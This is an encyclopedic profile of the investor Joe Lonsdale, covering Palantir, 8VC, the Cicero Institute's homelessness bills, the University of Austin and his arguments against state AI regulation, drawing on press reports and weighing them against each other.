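# Joe Lonsdale: Palantir co-founder, venture investor and political donor

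## From Stanford to Palantir, Addepar, OpenGov and 8VC

Joe Lonsdale, born in 1982 or 1983, is an American technology entrepreneur and investor. He is one of the five co-founders of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to intelligence agencies, armies and large businesses. He now runs 8VC, a venture capital firm that pools investors' money into funds and buys stakes in young companies. He also gives money to Republican campaigns and founded a think tank that researches and promotes public policy.

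People in government listen to him on AI partly because of this business record. He helped build one of the few Silicon Valley companies that grew by selling to American spy agencies, and his firm owns stakes in companies that make AI software and military equipment. In July 2026 the firm closed a $1.5 billion fund centred on AI. His business interests also mean he stands to gain or lose from the rules governments write.

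### Stanford, PayPal and Clarium

Lonsdale grew up in Fremont, California, and studied computer science at Stanford University. From 2002 to 2003 he edited The Stanford Review, a student paper with a libertarian and conservative slant. The investor Peter Thiel, who later became Lonsdale's mentor, had co-founded it in 1987. Lonsdale has since said that he chose the paper more out of contrarianism than politics, and that he would have joined the left-wing club if he had grown up in Arkansas.

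While a student, he interned at PayPal, the online payments company that Thiel had co-founded and ran. Some press reports wrongly call him a former PayPal executive. BuzzFeed News' *Inside The Breakup Of One Of Silicon Valley's Hottest VC Firms*, the fullest account of his early investing career, describes him as perhaps too junior to count as a member of the "PayPal mafia", the former employees who went on to found or lead companies such as YouTube, LinkedIn and Tesla. But he was friends with many of them, and the pitch for his first venture fund advertised these friendships.

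After eBay bought PayPal in 2002, Thiel started Clarium Capital, a hedge fund that bet on global economic trends, and Lonsdale became an early executive there. His friend Stephen Cohen, another Stanford computer science student, joined as an intern. Palantir grew out of this small group.

Sources differ on whether Lonsdale graduated in 2003 or 2004, and on whether Palantir was founded in 2003 or 2004. The founding dates probably differ because some sources count from the company's creation and others from the start of full-time work, which Cohen placed in 2004 in *The Path to Palantir* (2013), a talk to Stanford students.

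### Palantir

The idea for Palantir came from Thiel. Not long after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it occurred to him that PayPal's anti-fraud algorithms might help the US government find terrorists, according to *Does Palantir See Too Much?*, a 2020 profile of the company in The New York Times Magazine. A fraudulent payment can look like any other, and the fraud shows only when someone notices that several accounts share a card, an address or a computer. A terrorist cell can hide in the same way among millions of ordinary records.

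Suppose an agency suspects a man, A. Bank records show that A wired money to B, and phone records show that B often calls a certain mobile number. Airline records show that a traveller, C, gave that number when booking a flight, and that D paid for the ticket. No single entry means much, and the three sets of records are in separate databases with different formats, so an analyst who searches the airline's records for A finds nothing.

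Software can treat every person, account and phone number as a point, and every transfer, call or booking as a line between points. When two databases contain the same phone number, the software merges the two entries into one point. A now connects to B, B to the number, the number to C, and C to D. The analyst can start from A and follow the lines to a man nobody had thought to look for. This is only a lead, because the number could belong to a travel agent.

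Real cases involve far more data of the same sort. The Benton Institute's *Palantir Knows Everything About You* lists financial documents, airline reservations, mobile phone records and social media posts among the sources that the software searches, and describes the results as graphics that look like spider webs. Most of the engineering goes into making records from incompatible systems fit together, which the head of Palantir's London office told the Times Magazine was basically "plumbing work".

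The founders left the judgement to people. An early company paper, held by the National Security Archive, starts from the premise that human minds are best at spotting patterns and computers are best at managing large amounts of data. Cohen argued to the students that a computer cannot tell you how to frame a problem, and that the patterns that matter in intelligence work are often too sparse for an algorithm to find unaided. In *Why we built Palantir*, Lonsdale calls this approach "man-machine symbiosis" and argues that the best technology equips people to solve complex problems instead of automating them.

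Thiel's four co-founders were Lonsdale; Cohen; Nathan Gettings, a former PayPal engineer; and Alex Karp, a friend of Thiel's from law school who had a doctorate in social theory and became chief executive. Thiel supplied most of the early money. Gettings, Lonsdale and Cohen built the prototype. By Cohen's account, they had about eight weeks before a meeting with Gilman Louie, then president of In-Q-Tel, the venture fund the CIA uses to gain access to new technology. Cohen admitted that the prototype had more of "the lights and the fireworks" than working technology, but Louie liked it.

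In-Q-Tel invested an estimated $2 million in Palantir. Karp told the Times Magazine that the money mattered less than the access it brought to CIA analysts. Every two weeks Cohen and another engineer, Aki Jain, flew to Virginia with a new version of the software, watched the analysts use it, and flew home to revise it. Jain estimates they made about 200 trips between 2005 and 2009. Palantir still works this way, placing engineers in customers' offices to adapt the software to their work.

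Lonsdale's own role is less clear. He writes that he recruited most of the first 100 people to join, but he is the only source for that figure. The claim is plausible. In the Times Magazine's account, Cohen and Jain did the travelling and Thiel brought in Karp to win over customers, so hiring would have been an obvious job for a well-connected young co-founder.

His claims about the product call for more caution. Lonsdale credits the software with helping to prevent dozens of attacks on the United States and calls it the most sophisticated privacy engine in the world, with controls that mask private data and track what government users do. In the Times Magazine, several former CIA analysts said the software had underwhelmed them and their colleagues, while others who had worked at the agency praised it. Nobody has verified the popular story that it helped find Osama bin Laden. Critics concerned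 about privacy object to the merging of data itself. In 2020, when the US health department was running pandemic data through Palantir, activists and members of Congress feared that the information would be used for immigration enforcement.

Lonsdale left Palantir in 2009 but kept an advisory role and a stake, and much of his fortune comes from the company. Investors valued Palantir at about $1 billion in 2010 and $20 billion in 2015. It listed its shares in September 2020, having never made a profit. In 2025 it earned $1.63 billion on revenue of $4.48 billion, and its market value passed $400 billion.

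### Addepar and OpenGov

Lonsdale started Addepar in 2009 with Jason Mirra, a Palantir colleague, to work on a tamer version of the same problem. A very rich family may hold shares through several banks, plus property, private companies and stakes in a dozen funds, each reported separately and in its own format. Addepar's software combines these records so that an adviser can see what the family owns, how it has performed and where the risks lie. The customers are investment advisers, wealthy individuals and the companies that manage their money. Mark Zuckerberg was one of the earliest, and the bank Morgan Stanley signed up in 2017.

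By the age of 31, Lonsdale had worked full-time at only two of his start-ups, Palantir and Addepar, according to The Information, which interviewed him during his first years as a venture investor. Eric Poirier, another Palantir veteran, replaced him as Addepar's chief executive in 2013, and Lonsdale became chairman, a post he still holds. The company remains private and raised $230 million in 2025 at a valuation of $3.25 billion, up from $2.17 billion four years earlier. The *Biography* on Joe Lonsdale's website puts the sum on the platform at about $5 trillion. This is his own figure for the client wealth that the software tracks, which Addepar does not own or invest.

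Lonsdale co-founded OpenGov with Zachary Bookman in 2012. The company sells cloud software that helps local governments draw up budgets and manage their financial data, which many of them used to do in spreadsheets and ageing in-house systems. Bookman ran the company and Lonsdale chaired the board until 2024, when Cox Enterprises, a large family-owned American conglomerate, bought OpenGov for $1.8 billion.

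Intelligence, private wealth and local government are very different markets, but customers in all three have badly organised data and are slow to buy. Lonsdale told The Information that he liked businesses of this kind, where it can take five to seven years to show that the software works, because the wait keeps competitors out. By then he had also helped to start several smaller companies, including Zanbato, which serves institutional investors, and Backplane, a social media site connected to Lady Gaga.

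### Formation 8

In 2011 Lonsdale turned to venture capital, founding Formation 8 in San Francisco with Jim Kim, who had invested in energy technology at Khosla Ventures, and Brian Koo, whose extended family controls the South Korean conglomerate LG. They planned to back American start-ups and use Koo's connections to win them customers and partners in Asia. "We're making a macro bet," Lonsdale said in Fortune's *The hottest VCs since Andreessen* (2013), an article whose title compared the firm with Andreessen Horowitz, then the most talked-about newcomer in the field.

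LS Group, an industrial offshoot of LG that Koo's father ran, committed $50 million to start the first fund. The fund closed at $448 million in April 2013, and a second raised $500 million in December 2014. Formation 8's best-known success was Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets, in which it invested in mid-2013. Koo introduced Oculus to Samsung, which became its manufacturing partner. Facebook bought Oculus for $2 billion in March 2014. Salesforce bought another early holding, the data-analytics company RelateIQ, for $390 million. BuzzFeed News reported that the first fund had an internal rate of return of 84% by the end of 2015. This annual figure accounts for when money goes in and comes out, so a quick sale like that of Oculus raises it sharply.

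The Asian half of the plan went less well. Formation 8 had invested in Wish, a shopping app, and set up a joint venture to bring it to Korea. Wish's chief executive did not want to give its technology to the Korean engineers, so they began writing their own version. When he saw it on a visit to Seoul, he was furious because it looked to him like a rival product. At a staff meeting at his house in December 2013, Lonsdale told Koo and the Asian team that they had disappointed him, and he questioned how much the firm should keep spending in Asia. Koo wanted to invest in larger, later-stage Asian companies. The firm did take a stake in one, the Korean mobile company Yello Mobile, but Koo sensed that Lonsdale was not enthusiastic.

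In November 2015 Formation 8's partners announced that they would not raise a third fund. The official reason was that their investment interests had diverged. Primack (2015), in *What Caused Formation 8 To Split, and What Comes Next?*, accepted this explanation as true but incomplete. Nearly a dozen people in or around the firm told him that the deeper trouble was personal, and that a lawsuit against Lonsdale had made it worse.

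In January 2015 a former girlfriend, whom he had mentored while she was a Stanford undergraduate, sued him for sexual assault. He denied the claim and countersued for defamation. Both sides dropped their suits on 2 November 2015, as Reuters reported in *Former Stanford Student Drops Sex Assault Suit Against Silicon Valley Investor* (2015). The same day, Stanford reversed its finding against him and lifted its campus ban, citing "new evidence that came to light during litigation". His temporary suspension from mentoring and teaching remained, however, because the two had not disclosed their relationship, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford reverses campus ban on Joe Lonsdale* (2015).

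The suit did damage inside the firm largely because it came as a surprise. Koo was upset that he had no warning of it, BuzzFeed News found, and his father, whose company had anchored the first fund, saw the case as a stain on the family's name. Lonsdale told Koo that a lawyer had advised him to tell nobody. He rejected Primack's account of personal animosity, pointing out that he was helping to pay for a Korean restaurant Koo hoped to open in Palo Alto. Koo, too, told BuzzFeed News that they were still good friends, though in private he had said that the two "just married too fast". Most of this testimony is anonymous, but two reporters working eleven months apart heard much the same story. Money does not explain the break, since one of the firm's investors told Primack that a third fund would have been easy to raise.

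The partners released about a tenth of the second fund, giving up the fees on it, and split up. Koo's next firm, Formation Group, raised $354 million for its first fund. Axios reported in *Behind the failure of VC firm Formation Group* (2022) that the firm put the fund into bankruptcy protection after a run of bad investments. Lonsdale had no part in founding Formation Group, though the similar names have caused some confusion.

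### 8VC

Lonsdale's own successor firm opened in 2015 with 15 of Formation 8's 25 employees. It was first called 8 Partners and soon renamed 8VC. The firm dropped the Asian strategy and went back to early-stage American technology companies. Lonsdale moved it from San Francisco to Austin, Texas, in 2020.

8VC's funds have grown steadily, from $880 million for Fund V in 2023 to $998 million for Fund VI in March 2025 and $1.5 billion for Fund 7 in July 2026, according to EverythingStartups' *8VC Closes $1.5B Fund 7, Its Largest Fund to Date* (2026). 8VC's lawyers, Gunderson Dettmer, confirm the Fund VI figure in *8VC Announces $998M Fund, 8VC Fund VI*, and Vintage, one of 8VC's backers, confirms the Fund 7 figure in *8VC Closes $1.5B Fund to Back Founders in the AI Industrial Revolution* (2026).

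Estimates of how much 8VC manages vary by source. The usual figure, "over $6 billion", comes from the firm. Lonsdale used it in *Announcing 8VC Fund V* in 2023 for committed capital, the money that investors have promised over the years. It must be out of date, since the two funds raised since then add almost $2.5 billion. Sites that profile investment advisers give higher totals. RIA Intelligence's *EIGHT PARTNERS VC, LLC*, which uses the firm's legal name, lists $10.8 billion, TrueAdvisor's *Eight Partners VC, LLC* lists $11 billion and Altss' *Eight Partners VC* lists $13.4 billion. These figures are for assets under management, which normally include the present value of a firm's holdings, so they rise when its companies gain value. The profiles may also date from different months. A total above $10 billion looks like a fair estimate. 8VC earns a yearly management fee from its funds and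 a share of their profits.

Like most venture firms, 8VC invests in companies that founders bring to it, but it also starts companies itself through a programme called 8VC Build. Its partners pick an industry that they think software has served badly, recruit people who know it and engineers who can build for it, and put in the first money, often alongside outside investors. Lonsdale describes these as businesses "we want to back, but that don't yet exist". The approach appeals to the firm because a co-founder's share costs far less than a stake bought once a company has shown promise. But the firm has to do much of the early work, and nobody outside has yet tested the idea by choosing to pay for it.

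EverythingStartups' *8VC* lists Saronic, which makes unmanned boats for navies, among the companies that the firm's three founding partners built or co-founded. RIA Intelligence lists 8VC Build Saronic SPV II, with 31 investors and $53.3 million in assets. An SPV, or special purpose vehicle, pools money for a single investment, which lets a firm put more into one company than its main fund could sensibly risk.

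Defence is a recurring theme in the rest of the portfolio. Lonsdale was an early backer of Anduril, which makes drones, sensors and the software that controls them. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, had earlier started Oculus. Lonsdale also co-founded Epirus, which builds microwave weapons that disable drones' electronics, and sits on its board. In March 2025, 8VC led a deal that valued Cognition, the maker of an AI software engineer called Devin, at $4 billion. It has also invested in Bedrock Robotics, where former engineers from the driverless-car company Waymo are automating construction machinery.

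Fund 7 goes further in this direction. Lonsdale calls its theme the "American AI Industrial Revolution", and it covers manufacturing and healthcare as well as software and weapons. On 12 August 2026, six weeks after the fund closed, a vehicle named 8VC AI Fund VIII filed a notice with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Pipelineroad's *8VC AI Fund VIII Files 3(c)(7) Notice with SEC* (2026). The vehicle claimed the exemption for private funds that take money only from very wealthy individuals and large institutions.

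## The move to Austin, the Cicero Institute and the University of Austin

In November 2020 Lonsdale said he was leaving California for Austin with his family, his firm and his think tank, the Cicero Institute. He gave his reasons in *California, Love It and Leave It*, an opinion piece for The Wall Street Journal. He wrote that men on the streets of San Francisco had harassed and chased three of his colleagues' wives, that the police often failed to respond, and that the power kept going out. In March 2020, he wrote, his firm had asked the city to clarify its pandemic rules so that critical staff could work on Covid-19 testing, and nobody replied. He said zoning laws kept ordinary workers from living near their jobs, and he also blamed public-employee unions, slow environmental reviews and an "intolerant far left" that would not debate its opponents.

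Most of this is personal anecdote, and much of it concerns one city. Lonsdale said he would keep investing in California start-ups. Austin was also an odd choice for someone trying to get away from homeless encampments, because the city had lifted its ban on them in June 2019. Texas banned them statewide within a year of his arrival, under a law that followed a draft from his think tank.

### The Cicero Institute

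Accounts of when Lonsdale founded the Cicero Institute differ. Stateline's *Homeless Camping Bans Are Spreading. This Group Shaped the Bills* (2022) gives 2016, while The Salt Lake Tribune's *How a billionaire shaped Trump’s homelessness policy* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, gives a date about two years later. The Tribune article says the institute began with vague goals of "liberty, accountability and transparency" and did not mention homelessness, but the institute's own *Confronting Homelessness* calls the subject a keystone of its work since the founding.

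Lonsdale controls the Cicero Institute, which consists of two non-profits, Cicero Research and a lobbying arm called Cicero Action. In *Lonsdale Nonprofit Lobbies on Defense Policy Tied to His Investments*, Moore (2026) found from tax returns that Lonsdale is the sole member of both and can elect and remove their boards.

The institute's main tool is the model bill, a draft law that an advocacy group offers to legislators in many states. State legislators often have few staff and short sessions, so a finished draft saves them a lot of work. The head of a Texas homelessness charity told Route Fifty (2022) that he had seen copies of Cicero's bill on a staffer's desk in a lawmaker's office.

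The institute then lobbies for the draft. In New Mexico, Cicero Action hired a former state representative and a corporate lobbyist, according to Truthout's *A Tech Bro Think Tank Is Trying to Roll Back Evidence-Based Homelessness*. In Indiana, where two earlier attempts had failed, the bill's sponsor attended a Cicero conference shortly before the 2026 session. Cicero lobbyists worked on the bill, and three of its analysts testified for it. Catholic leaders had objected that a ban would hurt the poor, and sheriffs had objected that arrests would fill the jails, but the legislature passed the bill just before adjourning.

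A win in one state helps the Cicero Institute in the next, because legislators can point to a neighbour that has already acted. The institute has had the most success on homelessness, but it also works on healthcare, education, public safety and regulation, and advises states on AI bills.

### The homelessness bill

Cicero published its model bill, the Reducing Street Homelessness Act, in 2021. The bill bans camping on public land, sets fines of up to $5,000 for people who repeatedly break the ban, and lets the state penalise cities that refuse to clear their encampments. Under the North Carolina version, residents and business owners could sue a local government that allowed camping, according to WFAE's *Proposed camping ban moving swiftly through the NC Senate* (2026).

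Cities may set up official campsites instead, where people can stay for up to six months. Judge Glock (Judge is his first name), then the institute's chief policy officer, told legislators in 2022, "You need that stick and that carrot." But Eric Tars of the National Homelessness Law Center, which campaigns against these laws, told WFAE in June 2026 that no state with such a law had yet found a site for a campsite. North Carolina's bill would keep the campsites away from homes and from places where they might hurt businesses, and its Republican sponsor acknowledged that it came with no new money.

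The template also makes it easier to commit people to psychiatric treatment against their will, a legal procedure states have usually reserved for those who are dangerous or cannot look after themselves. *The Broligarch Think Tank Determined to Criminalize Unhoused People*, a hostile column by Ishimatsu, lists four aims from the institute's website: a ban on street camping, more involuntary commitment, payment of homelessness charities by results, and an end to funding for Housing First.

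Housing First gives homeless people permanent housing and offers them treatment, but doesn't require them to accept treatment, get sober or find work first. Missouri's 2022 law moved state money away from this approach by redirecting funds for permanent housing to temporary measures, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Successfully Fighting Against State and Local Homelessness Criminalization Bills*. The Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down on procedural grounds the following year because legislators had added it to an unrelated bill.

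By August 2024, legislators in fifteen states had introduced bills based on the template, and eight states had passed one. Two years later, The Salt Lake Tribune put those figures at 21 and 16, but it included any homelessness law that Cicero backed. Tars counted only camping bans that used Cicero's own language and found nine in June 2026. The 2024 figure seems closer to his definition, so the template itself may have spread more slowly than the Tribune's count suggests.

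It is also hard to say which laws the institute caused. Invisible People's *States Take New Approaches to Criminalizing Homelessness* lists Mississippi among the states that acted without Cicero's help, while The Salt Lake Tribune includes it among the bans that followed Cicero's first success. In June 2024, the Supreme Court changed the law nationwide, holding by six to three in *Grants Pass v. Johnson* that a city may punish people for sleeping outside even if they have nowhere else to go. Over the next year, cities across the country introduced more than 320 bills against homeless people and passed nearly 220, according to ACLU's *One Year Since Grants Pass*.

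Some states have since gone further than a ban. In 2026, Louisiana made unauthorised camping a crime and created a homelessness court, where defendants can choose treatment over jail (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026). Tars said the bill would make defendants pay for the treatment.

### From the states to Washington

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to favour states and cities that enforce camping bans and to move away from Housing First. Scott Centorino helped draft the order at the White House and is now a fellow at Cicero. Someone in the audience recorded him describing the process at a closed Cicero conference in June 2026. He said he consulted Cicero because "we didn't know what to do about it from a federal level." He later added that he had also spoken to federal homelessness officials and other outside groups. Lonsdale told the Times that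 Cicero's work was "obviously" one of the main influences on the administration's views.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) distributes most of the roughly $4 billion a year that the federal government spends on homelessness. About 90% of this aid has gone to long-term housing. A few months after the order, HUD tried to move two-thirds of it to time-limited programmes with work rules or compulsory treatment. Opponents sued, arguing that only Congress could make so large a change and that as many as 170,000 people could lose their homes. A federal judge blocked both the plan and a revised version, which cited Cicero four times, on procedural grounds.

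Cicero held its first homelessness summit in Washington on 5 June 2026 (Filter, *Protests as Cicero Institute Launches Homelessness Policy Summit*). Two days earlier, it had declared victory early, posting that the federal government had "just killed" Housing First. By late summer, HUD was appealing and still paying out the money under the old rules. *Trump's shift from 'Housing First' is causing upheaval for homelessness programs* (Ungar and Mulvihill, 2026) nonetheless described disruption for local services and the people who use them. HUD's proposed grant rules also gave states a new reason to pass Cicero's bill. The bill's sponsor in North Carolina argued that a camping ban would help the state compete for federal money.

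The institute's registered lobbying in Washington is instead on military procurement. Moore found that Cicero Action, under the name American Phalanx, lobbies Congress and the Pentagon through Anchor & Arrow, a firm that also represents Palantir and many 8VC companies. Virginia business records show that Anchor & Arrow is another name for Arpinum, a company Lonsdale controls. Cicero paid Arpinum more than $11.4 million from 2021 to 2024 for services and reimbursements. Some of that may be shared staff costs, because several of Cicero's directors run Arpinum, and the institute did not answer Moore's questions. Still, a non-profit Lonsdale controls is lobbying for changes in military buying that would help companies he owns stakes in.

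Critics see a similar motive behind the homelessness campaign because 8VC has invested in security businesses such as the Citizen app. This charge is weaker because Lonsdale would gain only slightly and indirectly from a camping ban, and he has argued against homeless encampments in much the same terms since he left San Francisco.

### The evidence on Housing First

Cicero argues that addiction and mental illness keep people on the street, and that Housing First addresses neither because it offers a flat with no conditions attached. Cicero Institute's *Homelessness* calls the present system "a racket" in which charities take public money for policies that "trap people in addiction and despair". Cicero also argues that many people will not accept treatment unless pushed. Devon Kurtz, who runs the institute's homelessness work, says they need "accountability" and "supervision", and that the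 threat of a fine or arrest saves lives by providing both.

The research on housing itself goes against the institute's position. The National Alliance to End Homelessness' *Take a Stand Against Criminalization of Homelessness* cites a review of 15 peer-reviewed studies of permanent supportive housing, which is long-term housing with support services. The review found that such housing reduced homelessness and significantly improved "housing stability", meaning people who moved in tended to stay housed. The alliance is an advocacy group and chose a review that supports its position, but the Times investigation also found substantial evidence that Housing First gets chronically homeless people housed, at least in the short term.

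The institute's case against Housing First is stronger on health. The program is expensive, and studies have not found that it consistently improves tenants' mental or physical health or lowers their death rates. The 15-study review reported only "little to no negative effects" on other outcomes. This can fairly be called a disappointing return on $4 billion a year if the purpose of homelessness policy is to get people off drugs, or a success if the purpose is to get them indoors.

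However, Cicero's treatment-first alternative does much worse by the same standard, because nobody has rigorously studied it. Margot Kushel, a physician who directs a homelessness research centre at the University of California, San Francisco, calls it "absurd" to think that fines will get people into treatment, since many are already desperate for it and cannot find a place. Kurtz replies that voluntary offers miss people who refuse help, which is surely true in some cases. But threats can only get people into treatment if places are available, and North Carolina's bill would not have paid for any.

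Lonsdale rejects the view that American capitalism causes homelessness, but in 2020 he blamed California's zoning for pricing low- and middle-income workers out of its cities. A housing shortage that pushes a nurse into a two-hour commute would presumably also push some poorer people onto the street.

### The University of Austin

In May 2021 a small group met at Lonsdale's home in Austin to talk about starting a university. The four founders were Lonsdale, the historian Niall Ferguson, the journalist Bari Weiss, and Pano Kanelos, then president of St. John's College, which is known for its Great Books curriculum. They announced the University of Austin, or UATX, that November. Kanelos promised a place "where intellectual dissent is protected and fashionable opinions are scrutinized". Lonsdale has been blunter about his motives, saying that "radical, far-left ideologues" had "conquered" Stanford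 and the Ivy League.

The founders of the University of Austin (UATX) recruited a board of well-known advisers, but some soon left. Robert Zimmer, a former president of the University of Chicago, resigned within days, saying the university's statements about higher education diverged from his own views. The psychologist Steven Pinker followed, and later said that UATX had confused free speech with the political right.

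The university had raised $200 million from 2,600 donors by November 2023, including the investors Bill Ackman and Jeff Yass and the Texas property developer Harlan Crow. Texas authorised it to award degrees in October 2023. For its first class, which started in September 2024, it received 551 applications, accepted 146 and enrolled 92, according to CollegeXpress' *University of Austin*. Every student had a full scholarship. In November 2025 Yass gave another $100 million and UATX abolished tuition fees permanently.

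### The April 2025 meeting

By then the founders had fallen out. In January 2025 Lonsdale, who chairs the board of trustees, led a group of trustees who persuaded the rest to replace Kanelos as president. Kanelos took the lesser post of chancellor. Lonsdale's group also wanted more technology and fewer Great Books in the curriculum.

Ellie Avishai ran the Mill Institute, a UATX affiliate that helped schoolteachers handle contentious subjects in class. She had written on LinkedIn that one could criticise DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion programmes) without tearing down the whole idea. On the morning of 3 March 2025, a colleague told her that the post had angered a major funder. By 5 pm that day, the university was closing her institute. In *Is the University Of Austin Betraying Its Founding Principles?*, Avishai gives her account and the university's response that it is "unapologetically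 opposed to DEI" and had been cutting partnerships that did not directly help its students. Both may be true, but the speed of the decision supports Avishai, since UATX had been planning a fundraising campaign around the institute as recently as January.

A month later, on 2 April, Lonsdale called the faculty and staff to a closed meeting. According to Politico, he told them they must subscribe to four principles, and that anyone uncomfortable with this should think about leaving. Wilkins, in *A College Dedicated to Fighting Cancel Culture Is Failing*, quotes the list as "anti-communism, anti-socialism, identity politics, and anti-Islamism"; the third presumably means opposition to identity politics. Michael Lind, a professor and political writer, asked what the terms meant. He was told that communists and socialists were people who did not believe in private property and "hate the rich",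 and that the board would decide case by case whether New Deal liberals could work there.

Faculty members told Politico that this was a sharp break from the open university they had joined. The objection is serious because a rule against socialists is a political test for employment, which the founders accused other universities of applying in practice. A vague rule may also silence people more than a strict one, since a lecturer who cannot tell where New Deal liberalism ends will avoid the subject. One student said that speech had never felt "so chilled" as in a UATX classroom.

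In February, Lonsdale posted that about a tenth of the people around the university thought it lowbrow to mock communists, adding, "Fortunately, I'm the chairman, not them!" Carlos Carvalho, who became president in May 2025, argued that autumn in an episode of Lonsdale's podcast called *Free speech is not enough* that universities miss the point when they answer every crisis with a call for more speech. When people complained that UATX had changed, Carvalho replied that it had always been a right-wing project.

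That is hard to reconcile with what the founders said in 2021, and several of the remaining advisers did not accept it. In July 2025 Lawrence Summers, the former Harvard president, resigned because he was "not comfortable with the course that UATX has set". The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, the writer Jonathan Rauch and Nadine Strossen, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union, also left. Kanelos left in October, and Lonsdale wrote a warm letter thanking him. The New York Sun's *Top Leadership Exodus Bedevils University of Austin, the 'Anti-Woke' College* reported 20 departures in 2025 among 54 non-faculty staff. Mike Shires, a former chief of staff who was among those who left, said some of this was ordinary turnover at a start-up.

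The University of Austin no longer presents itself as neutral. Its *Student Achievement* lists principles that still include "Freedom over dogma", but also "Faith over nihilism" and "America over apologism", and that describe the aim of forming a "counter-elite" of "strong Christians and Jews". Applicants can at least see this before they enrol, whereas staff hired under the 2021 promises could not see it before they joined.

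UATX had 150 students in 2025–26, and 91% of its first class returned for a second year. Tuition is free, though the university estimates other costs at about $25,000 a year. Since August 2025, it has been a candidate for accreditation, the outside approval that other universities and many employers look for in a degree. It hopes to be fully accredited before its first students graduate in 2028.

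## His case against AI regulation

Lonsdale thinks governments should punish people who use AI to do harm and otherwise leave its developers mostly alone. He has argued this in public since early 2025. His first targets were the activists and officials drafting AI rules for the states, but by September 2026 he was criticising OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude and one of his investments.

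### What he has said since 2025

In February 2025, Lonsdale wrote an opinion piece for Fox News about the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy non-profit. He said federal agencies under President Biden had committed nearly $5 million to it, and that legislators connected to it had introduced almost identical AI bills in several states, including Texas and Colorado. He objected to terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" and "high-risk", which he thought gave regulators too much discretion, and told states to pass narrow laws or none. His Cicero Institute also takes the same draft bills to many states, so his complaint about the federal money is stronger than his complaint about the similar bills.

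A few months later, Lonsdale wanted Congress to overrule the states. In *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, written in mid-2025 as the Senate considered a ban on state AI rules, he called himself "generally wary of increased power in D.C." but said that fifty different state systems would be worse.

Lonsdale talks more about people's fears of AI in his 2026 interviews. In Bair's *Why AI Doomers Have It All Wrong*, a friendly profile for The Daily Wire, he called AI "a potentially authoritarian technology in the wrong hands". On 9 June 2026, in CNBC's *Joe Lonsdale on SpaceX*, he complained of "dumb regulations" and said the government should not buy stakes in AI companies. According to a profile published with the transcript, he favours limited national rules and has warned that a government review process could become politicised.

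At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, Lonsdale conceded that "safety is a real thing" but urged care in responding to "fear and regulation". He still wanted narrow rules, and as few of them as possible.

### The fight over preemption

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Lonsdale bases his case for it on Congress's constitutional power over commerce between states. He writes that in the 1990s the country could not have tolerated an internet that was legal in South Dakota and illegal in North Dakota. Few people doubt that Congress has the legal power to set national AI rules. The dispute is mostly about whether Congress should stop states from acting before it has set such rules.

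The ban he supported would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing AI-specific rules for ten years. Republicans put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's 2025 budget bill. Senate procedure keeps non-budget matters out of such bills, so they rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, according to Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*.

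Seventeen Republican governors still objected to the ban, as Sanders and Schneier (2025) recount in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said it could let large technology companies exploit children and artists. The Senate removed it almost unanimously on 1 July 2025, which Hung (2026) calls "a clear rejection" in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*.

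Trump then tried to act without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and also cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. The following July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's argument that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law. No court has settled the matter. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one in May 2026, while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending.

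Some members of Congress have looked for a compromise. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan produced a House draft that would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to publish risk information, undergo outside audits and report serious incidents. The requirements would vary with developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would bar states from adding duties for developers in those three areas, but would let them keep general laws, protections for children and rules for people who use AI.

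By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. Congress had still not passed a preemption law by the end of that month, and Democrats take over the House in January 2027. Floor preemption would give Lonsdale a national standard, but start-ups would still face different rules in different states.

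### The cost to start-ups

Lonsdale's main argument for a single standard is that differing state laws hurt small companies most. Compliance is largely a fixed cost. If each of 20 states required its own $50,000 legal review, the total would be $1 million, which is a fifth of the budget of a start-up that spends $5 million a year but negligible for Google. Lonsdale's own example is a medical start-up that cannot afford lawyers in dozens of states. Levine (2025) makes the economic case at greater length in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute.

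This is one route to regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Lonsdale quotes George Stigler, the Chicago economist who argued in 1971 that industries generally get the regulation that suits them. Lonsdale says the biggest technology companies are "thrilled" by the prospect of a patchwork of rules that only they can afford to follow.

That last claim is doubtful. Sanders and Schneier point out that AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on arguing against a patchwork, and Leading the Future, a super PAC network, campaigns for light, federal-only rules. Large firms might well prefer a patchwork to a strict national law, but much of the industry's money has gone towards ending the patchwork.

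Sanders and Schneier also note that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local rules, and that AI companies already comply with stricter European rules. This argument applies better to a large company like Google than to one with ten employees and no lawyer.

The best reply is that the main state laws on advanced AI barely affect such a company. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only very well-funded companies can afford. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must still tell the state about serious incidents and publish a report when they release a model. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same revenue threshold. Lonsdale's medical start-up would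 almost certainly build on another company's model and fall outside both laws.

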